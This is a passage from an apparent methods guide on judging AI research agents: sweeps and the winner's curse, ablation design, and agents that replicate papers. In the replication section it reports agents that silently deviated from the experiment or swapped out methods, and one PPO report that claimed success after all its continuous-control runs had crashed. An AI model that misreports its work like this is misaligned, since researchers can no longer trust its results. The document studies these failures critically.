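MLGym, a 2025 benchmark for research agents, gives some support to the view that agents only adjust settings, because it found that leading models mostly tuned hyperparameters. Li cites that finding and responds with an analysis of variance. In 838 dashcam runs from after the last bug fix, the choice of architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in scores and hyperparameters for only 6%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because architecture's share fell to 50% when Li took ten runs from each architecture, so that the large groups no longer dominated. The analysis also describes the search space more than the agents. On the second collision dataset, Li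 trained 31 configurations drawn at random rather than chosen by an agent, and architecture still explained 75% of the variation.

The agents' proposals are better evidence that they did more than tune. Li's agents combined the features of three pretrained models, which was not an option in the original search space, although the best of these variants ranked only tenth.

It is harder to tell from Li's data whether a tuning program would have done as well. The Bayesian tuner in the comparison could pick only from configurations that the agents had already devised. Its best score after 500 picks was 0.995, slightly above the agents' 0.990. A random search that started from scratch reached 0.965 after 50 runs, while the agents reached 0.985. That comparison favors the agents, because their 50 runs came after some 7,500 earlier experiments had shown them which pretrained model worked best. All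 these scores are above the 0.9245 that Li reports as the best of the campaign, so they presumably come from a different evaluation. Automatic sweeps around promising configurations also did well, making up 7.6% of all experiments but 13% of the top 100.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, combined the two approaches. They used the language model to propose ideas and a Bayesian surrogate to choose which one to train next. They compared this with the plain agent loop on the autoresearch task, using the same coding model and five minutes per run. Both loops started at 1.007 bits per byte. The plain loop levelled off at 0.977 after about 255 runs, while the loop with the surrogate reached 0.934, a reduction that Yu and colleagues describe as 2.4 times as large. In a longer test, however, their plain loop reached about 0.956 after 875 experiments, which lowers the ratio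 to about 1.4, assuming the same starting point.

Some of the changes the combined system kept were not on any standard list of settings. The most valuable was a memory table for short sequences of text, which lowered bits per byte by 0.0275. This counts against the claim that agents only tune settings. But Yu and colleagues also tested the design of short antibody sequences, where the search space has fixed boundaries. There, a Bayesian optimiser built for that purpose did about as well as their best combined versions, and the language model alone did worse.

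Language models therefore seem most useful for inventing candidates, and statistical methods for choosing among them. The team's grid already specifies every candidate. An agent can still save the team a good deal of labour by launching runs and diagnosing crashes, but it probably won't find a better winner than a short script would.

### The winner's curse in a sweep of 40

Whoever runs the search, the best score can suggest an improvement that does not exist. Suppose that components A, B and C do nothing, so all 40 configurations would score 60 on average, and that seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. In a bell curve, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. That is an average of 0.9 runs in 40, so a score above 62 is unremarkable. The best of the 40 will score about 62.2 on average, and a team that compares it with a single baseline run at 60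 will see a false gain of 2.2 points.

The error grows slowly with the size of the sweep, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 configurations to about 2.6 for 150. A smaller sweep is therefore a poor remedy, because the team would give up three quarters of its candidates and still overstate the winner's score by 1.5 points.

Real configurations differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the formula for a bell-shaped spread of true quality. If the true scores have a standard deviation of *s* and the noise has one of *e*, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

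s² / (s² + e²)

If *s* and *e* are both 1 point, the winner of 40 will appear to be 3.1 points better than the average configuration, and half of that lead is luck. If *s* is 3 points and *e* is still 1, the winner will appear to lead by 6.8 points, and 90% of that lead is real. The curse is therefore worst late in a search, when the remaining candidates are about equally good. Luck also affects the order of the whole leaderboard. In Li's project, the correlation between the validation and test rankings was 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order.

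### Fresh seeds

The remedy is to train the winner again. With five fresh seeds each for the winner and the baseline, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.63 points. The winner's average will fall back to about 60, removing most of the spurious 2.2-point gain. The original winning run has to stay out of the average, because including it would add back about 0.4 points of that gain.

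Under the team's protocol, each side gets ten fresh seeds, for a total of 20 extra runs after a sweep of 80. Five seeds per side would need only ten runs, which take little compute compared with the sweep, but they can miss a modest gain. With five, the threshold is about 1.2 points, and a method that really adds 1.5 points would clear it only two times in three.

Jain and Linares built this remedy into a system for training neural networks that steer spacecraft (*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, 2026). The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could change only listed hyperparameters. Before each run it had to write down which result would count as a failure, and the software rejected any configuration that had already run. Nobody credited the loop's results until they had passed a separate audit, so the search itself could be optimistic.

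For the audit, Jain and Linares first measured the noise by training a fixed baseline on ten seeds. In a simulated rendezvous, the baseline left the spacecraft 4.04 metres from its target on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26 metres between seeds. An improvement counts only if the candidate's average over fresh seeds beats the baseline by at least two of these standard deviations and the candidate meets the safety constraint on every seed. After 57 experiments, the best single run ended 0.094 metres from the target. The configuration finally chosen in the audit averaged 0.101 metres over ten fresh seeds, 15 standard deviations better than the baseline.

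On Jain and Linares's second problem, docking around a forbidden zone, the best single run came from a network with 128 units per layer and had an error score of 0.33. When rerun on ten fresh seeds, the same configuration averaged 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network, with 256 units, averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so they chose that one.

A gain of 15 standard deviations would have passed almost any check, and the two-standard-deviation rule suits problems with gains that large. In the team's experiment, the rule would require an improvement of 2 points. A method with a true gain of 1.5 points would fail that test about seven times in eight, even with ten seeds on each side.

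Rerunning several finalists, as Jain and Linares did, reintroduces a small winner's curse. If three configurations are equally good and each gets five fresh seeds, the best of the three averages will be about 0.4 points too high. That is trivial next to a gain of 4 metres in 4.04, but if the whole effect is a point or two, the team would need one more set of seeds for the configuration it finally picks.

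### Rules for keeping a change

An agent loop chooses a winner every time it keeps a change. A stricter rule for keeping changes seems like the natural defence, and in October 2026 Hu and Tang tested several such rules.

Hu and Tang's loops improved written instructions rather than training code. A small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions for a task, such as sorting questions by type or solving school maths problems. It scored them on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 items. In the greedy version of the loop, the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher. Hu and Tang measured the instructions' true quality on 600 held-out items. They fixed the main study's design and hypotheses before the first of its 336 runs.

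The loops' final scores exceeded their held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Greedy acceptance looks dangerous because, in earlier runs, only 4% to 39% of proposals after the first rewrite, depending on the setting, really improved on the current version. The problem was clearest when the loop started from instructions that were already good. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

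The stricter rules still did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. One rule chose the best candidate on half the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, it ended 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance. A threshold based on how often proposals had helped in a pilot run ended 2.1 points behind. Neither difference was statistically significant. An ordinary significance test did much worse on question sorting, where it lost 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another, presumably because it rejected real improvements along with false ones. Hu and Tang suggest that greedy loops are partly protected because a lucky version's inflated score sets a high bar for the next candidate.

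An independent check of the final result was more useful. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This used a tenth of a small loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias from the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, as large as a typical gain, so 64 items are enough to detect a grossly inflated claim but not to confirm a modest one.

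Hu and Tang did not study code or training runs, and their numbers will not carry over to a sweep. Their finding does suggest that the team need not fuss over when an agent keeps a change and when it reverts one. The agent can search greedily as long as nobody quotes the loop's own score as the result. (Repeated scoring on the same data causes further trouble, which belongs with the independence of the evaluation.)

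### Searches vary too

Rerunning a configuration with fresh seeds shows how much its score varies, but not how much the outcome would vary if the agent repeated the whole search. Jain and Linares ran one search per problem, which they list as a limitation.

Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026, *ALPHALAB*) ran the same search five times from identical inputs. Their system, developed at Morgan Stanley, had GPT-5.2 look for the best small language model that one GPU could train in 20 minutes, in up to 50 experiments per search. The searches ended at 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020 bits per byte, with a mean of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 0.025.

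That spread changes how to read two of their other results. A simple loop in the style of autoresearch, also with 50 experiments, ended at 1.020. Hogan and colleagues consider AlphaLab's advantage robust because all five of its searches matched or beat that result. But they report only one result for the simple loop, and it lies about one standard deviation from AlphaLab's average. If simple loops vary as much as AlphaLab does, a second one could easily have done better than AlphaLab. The simple loop also cost less, with about $50 in model fees compared with about $150 for AlphaLab.

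The other result concerns the playbook, a document in which the system collects lessons from earlier experiments. A search without it ended at 0.994, which Hogan and colleagues report as a 2.5% loss relative to the full system's 0.970. But the five searches with the full system also averaged 0.994, so the apparent loss comes from comparing one search without the playbook to one of the luckier searches with it.

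Some differences are large enough to stand out anyway. With Claude Opus 4.6 in place of GPT-5.2, AlphaLab reached 0.758, more than nine standard deviations below the GPT-5.2 average. One search per model is weak evidence for a precise figure, but the random variation seen across the five repeats would not explain a gap of that size.

### Unequal tuning

Part of the advantage from extra tuning is noise. If the agent tries 40 configurations of the method and ten of the baseline, all equally good, the expected best scores are 62.2 and 61.5. The method appears to lead by about 0.6 points, but fresh seeds will remove that lead.

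Fresh seeds will remove just part of the lead. If the agent tuned the learning rate only for the method, the resulting advantage will persist on any number of seeds, and the team will wrongly credit it to A, B and C.

Machine-learning researchers made this mistake long before they had agents. In 2017, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom automatically tuned several language-model designs on a large scale. The standard LSTM, a type of network from 1997, outperformed more recent designs once it was properly tuned. Around the same time, Lucic and colleagues compared versions of the generative adversarial network, then a leading kind of image generator, and found that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. Hu and Tang cite a more recent example by Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that, with equal computing budgets, software evolved to steer an AI agent did not consistently beat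 giving the agent more computation per task.

Equal numbers of runs do not guarantee equal tuning. Jain and Linares compared their agent's 57 rendezvous experiments with 60 runs of random search. The agent's best error was 0.094 metres, and random search's was 0.635 metres. But random search drew from a narrower range of training lengths, and the agent's winner trained for longer than that range allowed. Jain and Linares acknowledge this and call the comparison suggestive rather than decisive.

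An equal number of evaluations also doesn't always mean an equal search. Hu and Tang gave two versions of an automatic instruction-writer 1,000 evaluations each. One version scored candidates on 256 items and the other on 16. By the end, the 256-item version had found three candidates and made only a tenth as many revision attempts as the 16-item version.

Agents add a form of tuning that isn't included in the count of runs. An agent working on the method will read the method's logs, repair crashes and notice bugs, while the baseline may run exactly as someone wrote it years ago. If the agent fixes a fault in the method's data loading, it should check the baseline for the same fault.

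### Accepting the result

For a sweep like the team's, the following rules cover most of the ways a winner can mislead:

1. Measure the seed noise on the baseline before the sweep. Ten runs are enough for a rough figure.
2. Check that every setting in the sweep changes what the code does. In Li's project, the software silently ignored the choice of training objective until a bug fix, so the earlier scores could not show whether focal loss helped.
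3. Give the baseline the same ranges, the same number of runs, the same training time and the same repairs as the method. Where these conflict, choose one before the sweep and report the others.
4. Use the sweep's best score only to choose the winner. The reported score is the average over fresh seeds, without the run that won.
5. If several configurations are within about two points of the winner, treat them as tied. Choose the cheapest, or rerun them all and then test the best on another set of seeds.
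6. State how many configurations each side tried, next to the result.
7. Repeat the whole search several times before claiming that one way of searching is better than another.
8. If the gain on fresh seeds falls short of the threshold in the protocol, keep the baseline, however good the winning run looked.

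## Running ablations and reading them

Suppose the team's method passes those checks and averages 66 on fresh seeds, six points above the baseline. The team wants to know which of the three components produced the gain. Component A is a filter that drops harmful documents from the training data, B is an extra training objective that penalises unsafe answers, and C is a small layer added to the network.

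An ablation estimates the difference that a component makes with everything else as specified. If f is the average score over many seeds, the effect of A in the full method is

f(A, B, C) − f(B, C)

The team still has to specify what "everything else" means.

### What stays the same

Removing A, the filter, also leaves the model with more documents. To measure the effect of the choice of documents rather than their number, the team should replace A with a filter that drops the same number at random. Removing C makes the network smaller, so replacing it with a plain layer of the same size is the better comparison for testing whether C's design matters. The team should remove C without replacing it if they want to decide whether to include it.

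The replacement matters even more when researchers switch off part of a finished model without retraining it. The rest of the network still depends on input from that part, so they have to substitute something, such as zeros or the part's average output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes the constant that harms performance least, since other values can disrupt the rest of the network in addition to removing the part's contribution. The usual replacements typically did far more damage than this constant, so most of the part's apparent importance came from the replacement. Retraining avoids this problem because the remaining parts adapt, but it requires a full training run per seed. An agent told only to "ablate C" might well disable the layer in the finished model, which takes seconds.

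The team also has to decide whether to retune after each removal. Keeping the full method's learning rate measures the effect of deleting A from the finished recipe. Retuning measures how good the method could be without A, which is usually the fairer test of whether A is needed. If the full method scores 66, and the method without A scores 64 at the old learning rate and 65.5 at its own best one, then A adds 2 points by the first measure and half a point by the second. The three components form eight combinations, and two of them, the baseline and the full method, have already had a sweep. Sweeping the other six would take 240 runs. A compromise that takes fewer runs is to retune only the learning rate, at five runs per combination, and then score the chosen settings on fresh seeds to avoid the winner's curse.

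The protocol should also state whether the main comparison gives both methods the same number of training steps or the same computing time. If B's extra calculation makes each step 25% slower, the method without B could train for 12,500 steps in the time the full method needs for 10,000. Comparing at equal steps tests whether B improves training, and comparing at equal time tests whether the improvement is worth the slower steps.

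### When two components do the same job

The agent retunes, trains and reports these averages, all with C in place:

| | With B | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| With A | 66 | 65.5 |
| Without A | 65.5 | 61 |

Removing both the filter and the extra objective lowers the score by 5 points, but removing either one alone lowers it by only half a point. The two evidently have much the same effect, so either can largely make up for the loss of the other. A standard ablation table would include only the full method and the single removals, so a reader would conclude that both components are nearly useless. A team that deleted both on that basis would lose most of its gain.

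*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which describes a recommendation system, gives the formula for such an *interaction*. It subtracts the scores of the two single versions from the sum of the scores with both components and with neither:

66 − 65.5 − 65.5 + 61 = −4

A result of zero would mean that the two effects add up. The −4 means that A and B, which each give 4.5 points alone, together give 4 points less than the sum of those gains. The opposite pattern also occurs. If A and B worked only as a pair, removing either one would lose all 5 points, and their contributions in the standard table would add up to 10.

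*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures how strongly GPT-2 small, an early language model, prefers valid end years in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Ablating one early layer lowered the preference by 0.374, and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about 24% more than the sum of the two separate effects. The second layer partly compensates for the loss of the first, so ablating one layer at a time understates their joint importance.

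Adding components one by one does not solve the problem. If the team starts from C and adds A first, A appears to contribute 4.5 points and B half a point. If it adds B first, the two figures are swapped.

A *factorial design*, which trains every combination of components, is the reliable way to find interactions. Three components give eight combinations, and *CONCORD-Rec* trains all eight independently with the same total budget. Each additional component doubles the number of combinations, so it adds a fourth only to the best and most informative ones. *Fourier Transformers for Latent Crystallographic Diffusion and Generative Modeling* (2026) had five components and avoided training all 32 combinations by following a path that switched components on and then off again. One component consistently made training worse, and several others that had helped in earlier prototypes no longer did.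 Some effects seemed to depend on interactions, but determining whether they did would have taken more seeds.

Statisticians often reduce the number of runs by using a half fraction, a balanced selection of half the combinations. One half fraction the team could run is the full method, A alone, B alone and C alone. Suppose C adds 1 point whatever else is present, and A alone and B alone each score 64.5. The two versions with C average 63.5 and the two without it average 64.5. C appears to lower the score by a point when it really raises it by one, because this selection cannot separate C's effect from the interaction between A and B. Half fractions are useful when there are many components and interactions are probably small, but here the team has reason to expect a large interaction.

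An effect can also depend on the task. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a factorial ablation of four add-ons for an agent that sets up scientific simulations. For a fluid-dynamics program, the most useful add-on was a check that stopped the agent from finishing with files missing. For a molecular simulator, the gain came from stored notes and document search. On harder tasks with a geophysics simulator, the add-ons raised the average score from 0.720 to 0.789 and cut the standard deviation between runs about 16-fold. A table of averages would leave out that gain in reliability, so an agent running an ablation should also report the spread for every combination.

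### How many runs it takes

The averages in the example are exact, but real ones contain seed noise. For a difference of δ points and a seed noise of σ, the number of seeds per version is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ and δ both at 1 point, n is about 16, so eight combinations take 128 runs. Halving δ quadruples n, so detecting the half-point effect of removing A takes about 63 seeds per version. With the ten seeds of the team's original protocol, an ablation would miss that effect about four times in five, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that A has no effect. Single-run ablations, such as those Anthropic ran on its own research harness, can detect only effects much larger than the seed noise.

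The factorial design uses the same 128 runs to estimate every effect. To estimate A's average effect over all settings of B and C, the team compares the 64 runs with A to the 64 without it, which is enough to detect an effect of half a point. Four seeds per combination, or 32 runs in total, would be enough to detect an average effect of 1 point. Large interactions also take few runs to detect. With four seeds in each of the four cells of the table above, or 16 runs, the interaction has a standard error of 1 point, so the team would detect an interaction of −4 about 98% of the time. It makes sense to train all eight combinations on four seeds first, then use the remaining runs, with new seeds, for the comparisons that matter.

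Three components give seven possible effects: one for each component, one for each pair and one for all three together. If none is real, the chance that at least one appears significant is about 30%. The protocol should therefore name the effects the team will test and label the rest exploratory.

An agent can write eight versions of the code, launch the jobs and fill in the table while the researcher does something else, so labour, the usual reason for testing one component at a time, is no longer much of an obstacle. Computing power is still a limit. The 128 runs exceed the 100 in the team's whole original experiment. At five minutes a run, as in autoresearch, they would take less than 11 hours on one GPU. If each run takes a day, they would occupy eight GPUs for 16 days.

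AI also makes it easy to run too many ablations, because each one takes little human effort. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a language model proposes ablations and a coding agent runs them until it has "a sufficient number of experimental results". The protocol's stopping rule should therefore cover ablations too.

### Can models plan the ablations?

The team chose its own ablations, but it could have asked the agent to propose them. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) measures how well models do this in two tasks. The author task uses 83 papers containing 230 ablations. A model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablations, which the benchmark compares with those in the full paper. The reviewer task uses 350 conference submissions. The model reads a complete submission and names up to two missing ablations, which the benchmark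 compares with the reviewers' requests.

A panel of three language models decides by majority vote whether a proposal matches. Its agreement with human annotators was only moderate, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best planner in the newest version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4, found 52% of the ablations in the author task and 37% in the reviewer task, or 45% on average, and only about a third of its proposals matched. Letting a model work as an agent, with tools and several steps, did not improve on a single prompt. OpenAI has released newer models since, so these scores may understate what is now possible.

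A proposal that doesn't match the paper could still be a good idea. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals by hand. They found that 58 matched the paper and only seven of the other 47 were valuable, so the benchmark seems to reject few good ideas. Ten PhD students scored 0.66 on a measure combining completeness and precision, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Each student chose a paper from a list of 15, which may have helped, but the gap is large.

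The models were better at suggesting removals than replacements. When a good ablation needed a substitute component, they often suggested changing a hyperparameter instead. A team that asks an agent for an ablation plan may therefore get another small sweep, without the replacement that would make the comparison fair, such as a random filter or a layer of the same size.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ABGEN*, tested something closer to delegation under a protocol. The model receives the background, method and main results of a language processing paper and must design an ablation of one named component. The benchmark contains 1,500 examples from 807 papers. Experts graded samples of the designs from 1 to 5 for importance, consistency with the paper, and clarity. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for human experts. Common faults included contradicting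 the paper's setup and ablating only part of the component.

An automated judge, GPT-4.1-mini, missed this gap, giving DeepSeek's designs an average of 4.68 and the experts' 4.66. Its scores for individual designs correlated only weakly with human scores, at 0.16 to 0.33 depending on the criterion. Zhao and colleagues tried 14 models as judges, and the highest correlation with human scores for overall quality was 0.31. A second model's approval is therefore poor evidence that an ablation plan is sound.

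A short human review may be worth more. Experts wrote up to 50 words of feedback on 20 of GPT-4o's failed designs, and the average clarity score rose from 2.0 to 4.6 after the model revised them. Zhao and colleagues chose low-scoring designs and did not compare them with designs that the model rewrote without feedback, so some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, but reading one page before 128 runs start takes little time.

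Both benchmarks test only the plan, so a model could propose the right ablation and then remove the wrong lines of code without lowering its score on either.

### An agent that reproduces a model and then ablates it

Agents can also fail when carrying out a plan. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) instructs its ablation agent that "ending your turn after editing without evaluating is a FAILURE", which suggests that agents sometimes write an ablation and stop without running it.

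*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system for virtual-cell models, which predict how gene activity in a cell changes when scientists disable or boost particular genes. The system installs the published code of three such models (CPA, GEARS and BioLORD), reruns the original training and checks whether the main scores fall within 5% of the published ones. It then lists the components, chooses which to ablate next based on the effects found so far, and makes each change in a separate copy of the code. Requiring a working baseline is a good rule, because ablating a broken model gives no useful results.

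The system completed 96.3% of reproduction tasks and 92.0% of ablation tasks without help. Xia and colleagues multiply the two rates for each model and get an average of 88.9% for the whole process, compared with 59.0% for six human experts who had two hours per task and could not consult outside sources. A task cost about $6.30 in model fees and took 45 minutes, excluding training. The completion rates count tasks that ran to the end, whether or not the ablation isolated the right component.

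Xia and colleagues report that the system identified 93.3% of the five most important components in each model. Three experts per model supplied the reference ranking, but only after reviewing the ablation results. If a faulty ablation made a component look important, the experts might have ranked it highly too, so the 93.3% is not an independent check of correctness.

The results also depend heavily on the measure. In GEARS, removing the part that passes information between related genetic changes raised the squared prediction error by 89.7% but lowered the correlation between predicted and true values only from 0.9875 to 0.9755. Xia and colleagues call a component critical if its removal changes the primary measure by at least 5%. Their results list the largest change for each of 18 components. Seven pass the threshold by squared error, but only one does by correlation, which their settings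 name as the primary measure. An agent that could choose the measure after the runs could report either seven critical components or one.

About half of the system's failures occurred when it tried to match a component in the paper to lines of code. For one BioLORD component, the system stopped after ten attempts with the message "No tracked files were modified". Stopping was much better than training an unchanged model and reporting that the component has no effect.

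### Faulty ablations

A faulty ablation usually produces a plausible number, so the team needs to look for other signs:

| Fault | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The switch has no effect | The loss matches the full method's at every step | Count how often the component runs, which should be zero after removal |
| Part of the component remains | Its outputs still appear in the log | Search the code for other uses, and start without saved models or cached data |
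| The removal changes something else | The edit touches shared code | Switch off A, B and C together and compare with the original baseline |
| The network shrinks | The parameter counts differ | Add a version with a plain layer of the same size |
| The data order changes | The first batches differ on the same seed | Give the data order its own random-number generator |
| The initialisation changes | Shared layers start with different weights | Compare the starting weights before training |
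| The scoring changes | The results files differ in columns or number of prompts | Score every version with the same locked script |

Removing layer C can change the data order and initialisation even if nobody edits them, because programs often draw all their random numbers from one sequence. Creating C uses some of those numbers, so when the agent removes it, every later draw shifts and seed 101 gives different starting weights and a different data order. This averages out over many seeds, but with one or two it can look like an effect of C.

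Keeping the draws the same may also reduce the number of runs needed. If the scores of two versions on the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them seed by seed halves the number of seeds needed, from 16 to 8. The team should measure the correlation before relying on it, since small changes early in training can grow until the two runs have little in common. Filter A changes the data itself, so its runs cannot match exactly.

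Matching losses are a sign that a switch may not work, but different losses do not prove that it does, because many GPU programs give slightly different results each time, even with the same code and seed. A more reliable check is to log how many documents the filter dropped, how often the program calculated the extra objective, and whether data passed through the added layer.

Conditions outside the code can differ too. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared an AI agent that followed the steps of the scientific method with a stripped-down loop. Both could search the web, so unequal access might have explained a difference in results, but access did not differ materially between them. The structured agent's work looked more coherent but its measured results were worse, so anyone judging the agents by how scientific their reasoning sounded would have chosen the wrong one.

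Before the full runs begin, the research agent can make most of these checks by training each of the eight combinations for 50 steps. That is 400 steps in all, or 4% of one full run. If any check fails, the agent should stop and ask before repairing the switch.

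## Replicating a result without changing the experiment

Suppose the team publishes its method and claims that it raises the average safety score from 60 to 66. A second team wants to use the method and asks a research agent to check the claim first. The agent can rerun the published code, rebuild the method from the paper, or test the claim under new conditions, such as on a larger model.

| Replication | What success shows | What failure could mean |
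|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | The code produces the published score | Missing files, different software or hardware, or a published score that came from other code |
| Rebuilding from the paper | The description is sufficient, and the result does not depend on a quirk of the original code | A detail missing from the paper, a mistake by the agent, or a false claim |
| Testing under new conditions | The claim holds beyond the original experiment | A limit to the claim, or a poor attempt |

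A rerun is the weakest test of the claim because it repeats any mistakes in the code. If the scoring script counts empty answers as safe, the rerun will too, and it will return 66 again. An agent that rebuilds the method writes its own scoring script and will probably get a different score.

Rerunning and rebuilding can be different experiments, because papers and their code sometimes disagree. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) examine this problem in *SciCoQA*. If the paper gives a weight decay of 0.1 and the code uses 0.01, a rerun tests 0.01 and a rebuild tests 0.1. Papers also leave details out. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) observe that replication typically reveals these gaps and that filling them takes the same kind of exploration as open-ended research. The agent should list every gap it filled, since a wrong guess can make a true claim look false.

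A failure under new conditions does the least damage to the original claim, because a method that doesn't help a larger model may still help the original, smaller one. In a 2026 call for papers, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the generalizability of published claims separately from reproduction and replication.

### How well agents rerun and rebuild

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) measures how much harder replication becomes when the agent starts with less code. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses four papers that other researchers had already replicated. Kim and colleagues chose 85 functions that the experiments cannot run without, and removed one to five at a time from the published code. The agent receives the remaining code, the commands that run the experiments and the paper without its numerical results. It has to write the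 missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code gives.

With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the time and GPT-4o 35.3%. With two missing, they passed 9.6% and 8.5% of the time, and with five, most models scored close to zero. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the steep drop is still informative. An agent that gets each function right 36.5% of the time, independently, would get two right 13% of the time and five right less than 1% of the time, so compounding errors explain most of the drop. By the same arithmetic, an agent that writes 95% of functions correctly would get all 20 functions of a paper right only 36% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its mistakes.

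Agents have since become very good at rerunning published code. CORE-Bench gives an agent a paper's code and data, and the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the output. The maintainers of the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in new agent software. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then found errors in 15 of the old tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers the agent could read from files already in the folder. On their corrected version of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others 97.4%. However, as *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out, the tasks come from projects already known to be reproducible.

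PaperBench tests the harder task of replicating 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 without the authors' code. When it appeared in 2025, the best agent earned 21% of the available credit. Current performance is less clear because LLM Stats' *PaperBench* lists only one model, Kimi K2.5, at 63.5%, and doesn't specify whether the score comes from the full benchmark or a lighter version that grades the code without running it. Because the benchmark gives partial credit, even 63.5% on the full version would not mean that the model had replicated 63.5% of the papers.

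*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of the two jobs. It gave agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, along with whatever the original researchers had released, and fixed one result from each as the target. The best agent reached the target for 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those where it had to train the model itself, and 15% of those where it also had to write the code. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest current agents would probably do better. But the gap between 41% and CORE-Bench's near-perfect scores is probably also partly due to the papers, which nobody had selected for running smoothly.

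### A contract for the experiment

An agent can also finish an experiment that is no longer the one in the paper. In August 2026, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, introduced ABE-Ralph, a system meant to catch this. Before the agent starts, the system writes a contract with three kinds of constraints:

- Structural constraints name the parts that the code must contain. For U-Net, a network that outlines objects in medical images, they include the decoder and the connections that carry fine detail across the network.
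- Procedural constraints cover the data, the training and the hyperparameters, such as a minimum number of training examples.
- Evaluative constraints fix the measure, the baseline and the direction of the claimed difference.

These constraints overlap substantially with the team's eleven-line protocol. An agent running on Claude then looks for the real dataset and existing code, tries the pipeline on five to ten examples, runs the full experiment and writes a report. Three checks follow.

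The numerical check compares the new scores with the published ones. If m is the method's score, b is the baseline's and an asterisk marks the published values, the replication passes when

sign(m − b) = sign(m\* − b\*) and |m − m\*| / |m\*| ≤ ε

To count as a replication, the method must beat the baseline if it did so in the paper, and its score must be within a tolerance ε of the published one. This test can be loose. If the paper reports 66 against a baseline of 60, a tolerance of 5% would let the second team pass with 62.7, even though more than half of the six-point gain would be missing. Comparing the gains would be better. If both teams ran ten seeds each for the method and the baseline, and the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, chance alone would rarely make the two gains differ by more than about 1.2 points.

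For the semantic check, Claude judges whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. This should catch hard-coded scores, for example. For the structural check, a program parses the code and looks for the required parts.

The pseudocode in the appendix specifies weaker checks than this description suggests. The numerical check only confirms that the results file has entries for the right datasets and method, and its outcome affects the final verdict only if the file is missing. Claude receives the claims and the agent's report but not the code. The structural check looks for the parts listed in the contract, but the one contract that Yu and colleagues print lists none.

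### Thirty runs, 13 of them clean

Yu and colleagues had the system replicate 30 well-known machine-learning methods, one run each. They report that 93% of runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30, or 43%, passed without a fault:

| Outcome | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13 | ResNet, an image classifier, beat plain networks as expected |
| Incomplete | 16 | The object detector YOLO had no results on a main benchmark |
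| Silent deviation | 6 | PEGASUS, a text summariser, trained from scratch after its pretrained model failed to load |
| Method replaced | 5 | In a test of document search, the generator answered from memory when the search failed |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | Without large-scale pretraining, the Vision Transformer lost to older image networks |
| Results mislabelled | 2 | A results file used both "acc" and "accuracy" |

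The categories overlap, so the 17 faulty runs contain 33 faults. Sixteen of these runs were incomplete. In five of the 17, the only faults were missing results or wrong labels. The other 12, or 40% of all runs, had a fault that could lead a reader to the wrong conclusion about the method.

An unreported deviation can make a failed replication look successful. In one replication of PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error, all nine runs on simulated robots with continuous movements crashed. The report still claimed success at continuous control, based on a simple game in which the player can only push a cart left or right. Had the report mentioned the crashes, readers would have known that the claim was untested.

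The reversed conclusions are harder to prevent because they can happen even when the code is correct and the agent discloses the scale. The Vision Transformer's advantage depended on pretraining on a very large dataset. A small run without that step tests whether the design does better with little data, which the original paper did not claim. PEGASUS lost to two rival models for a similar reason, after three passes over 50,000 examples replaced its usual pretraining.

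The counts are rough. With 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 27% to 61% for clean runs and 10% to 37% for silent deviations. Yu and colleagues chose the tasks themselves, and "clean" means only that their automated checks found no fault. They report no human check of the labels. A program assigns the fault types by looking for phrases such as "from scratch" or "time budget", so an openly reported change could get the same label as a hidden one. The label "method replaced" is also too broad. In two of the five runs labeled this way, the main fault was that the baseline never ran, and in another, training was unstable.

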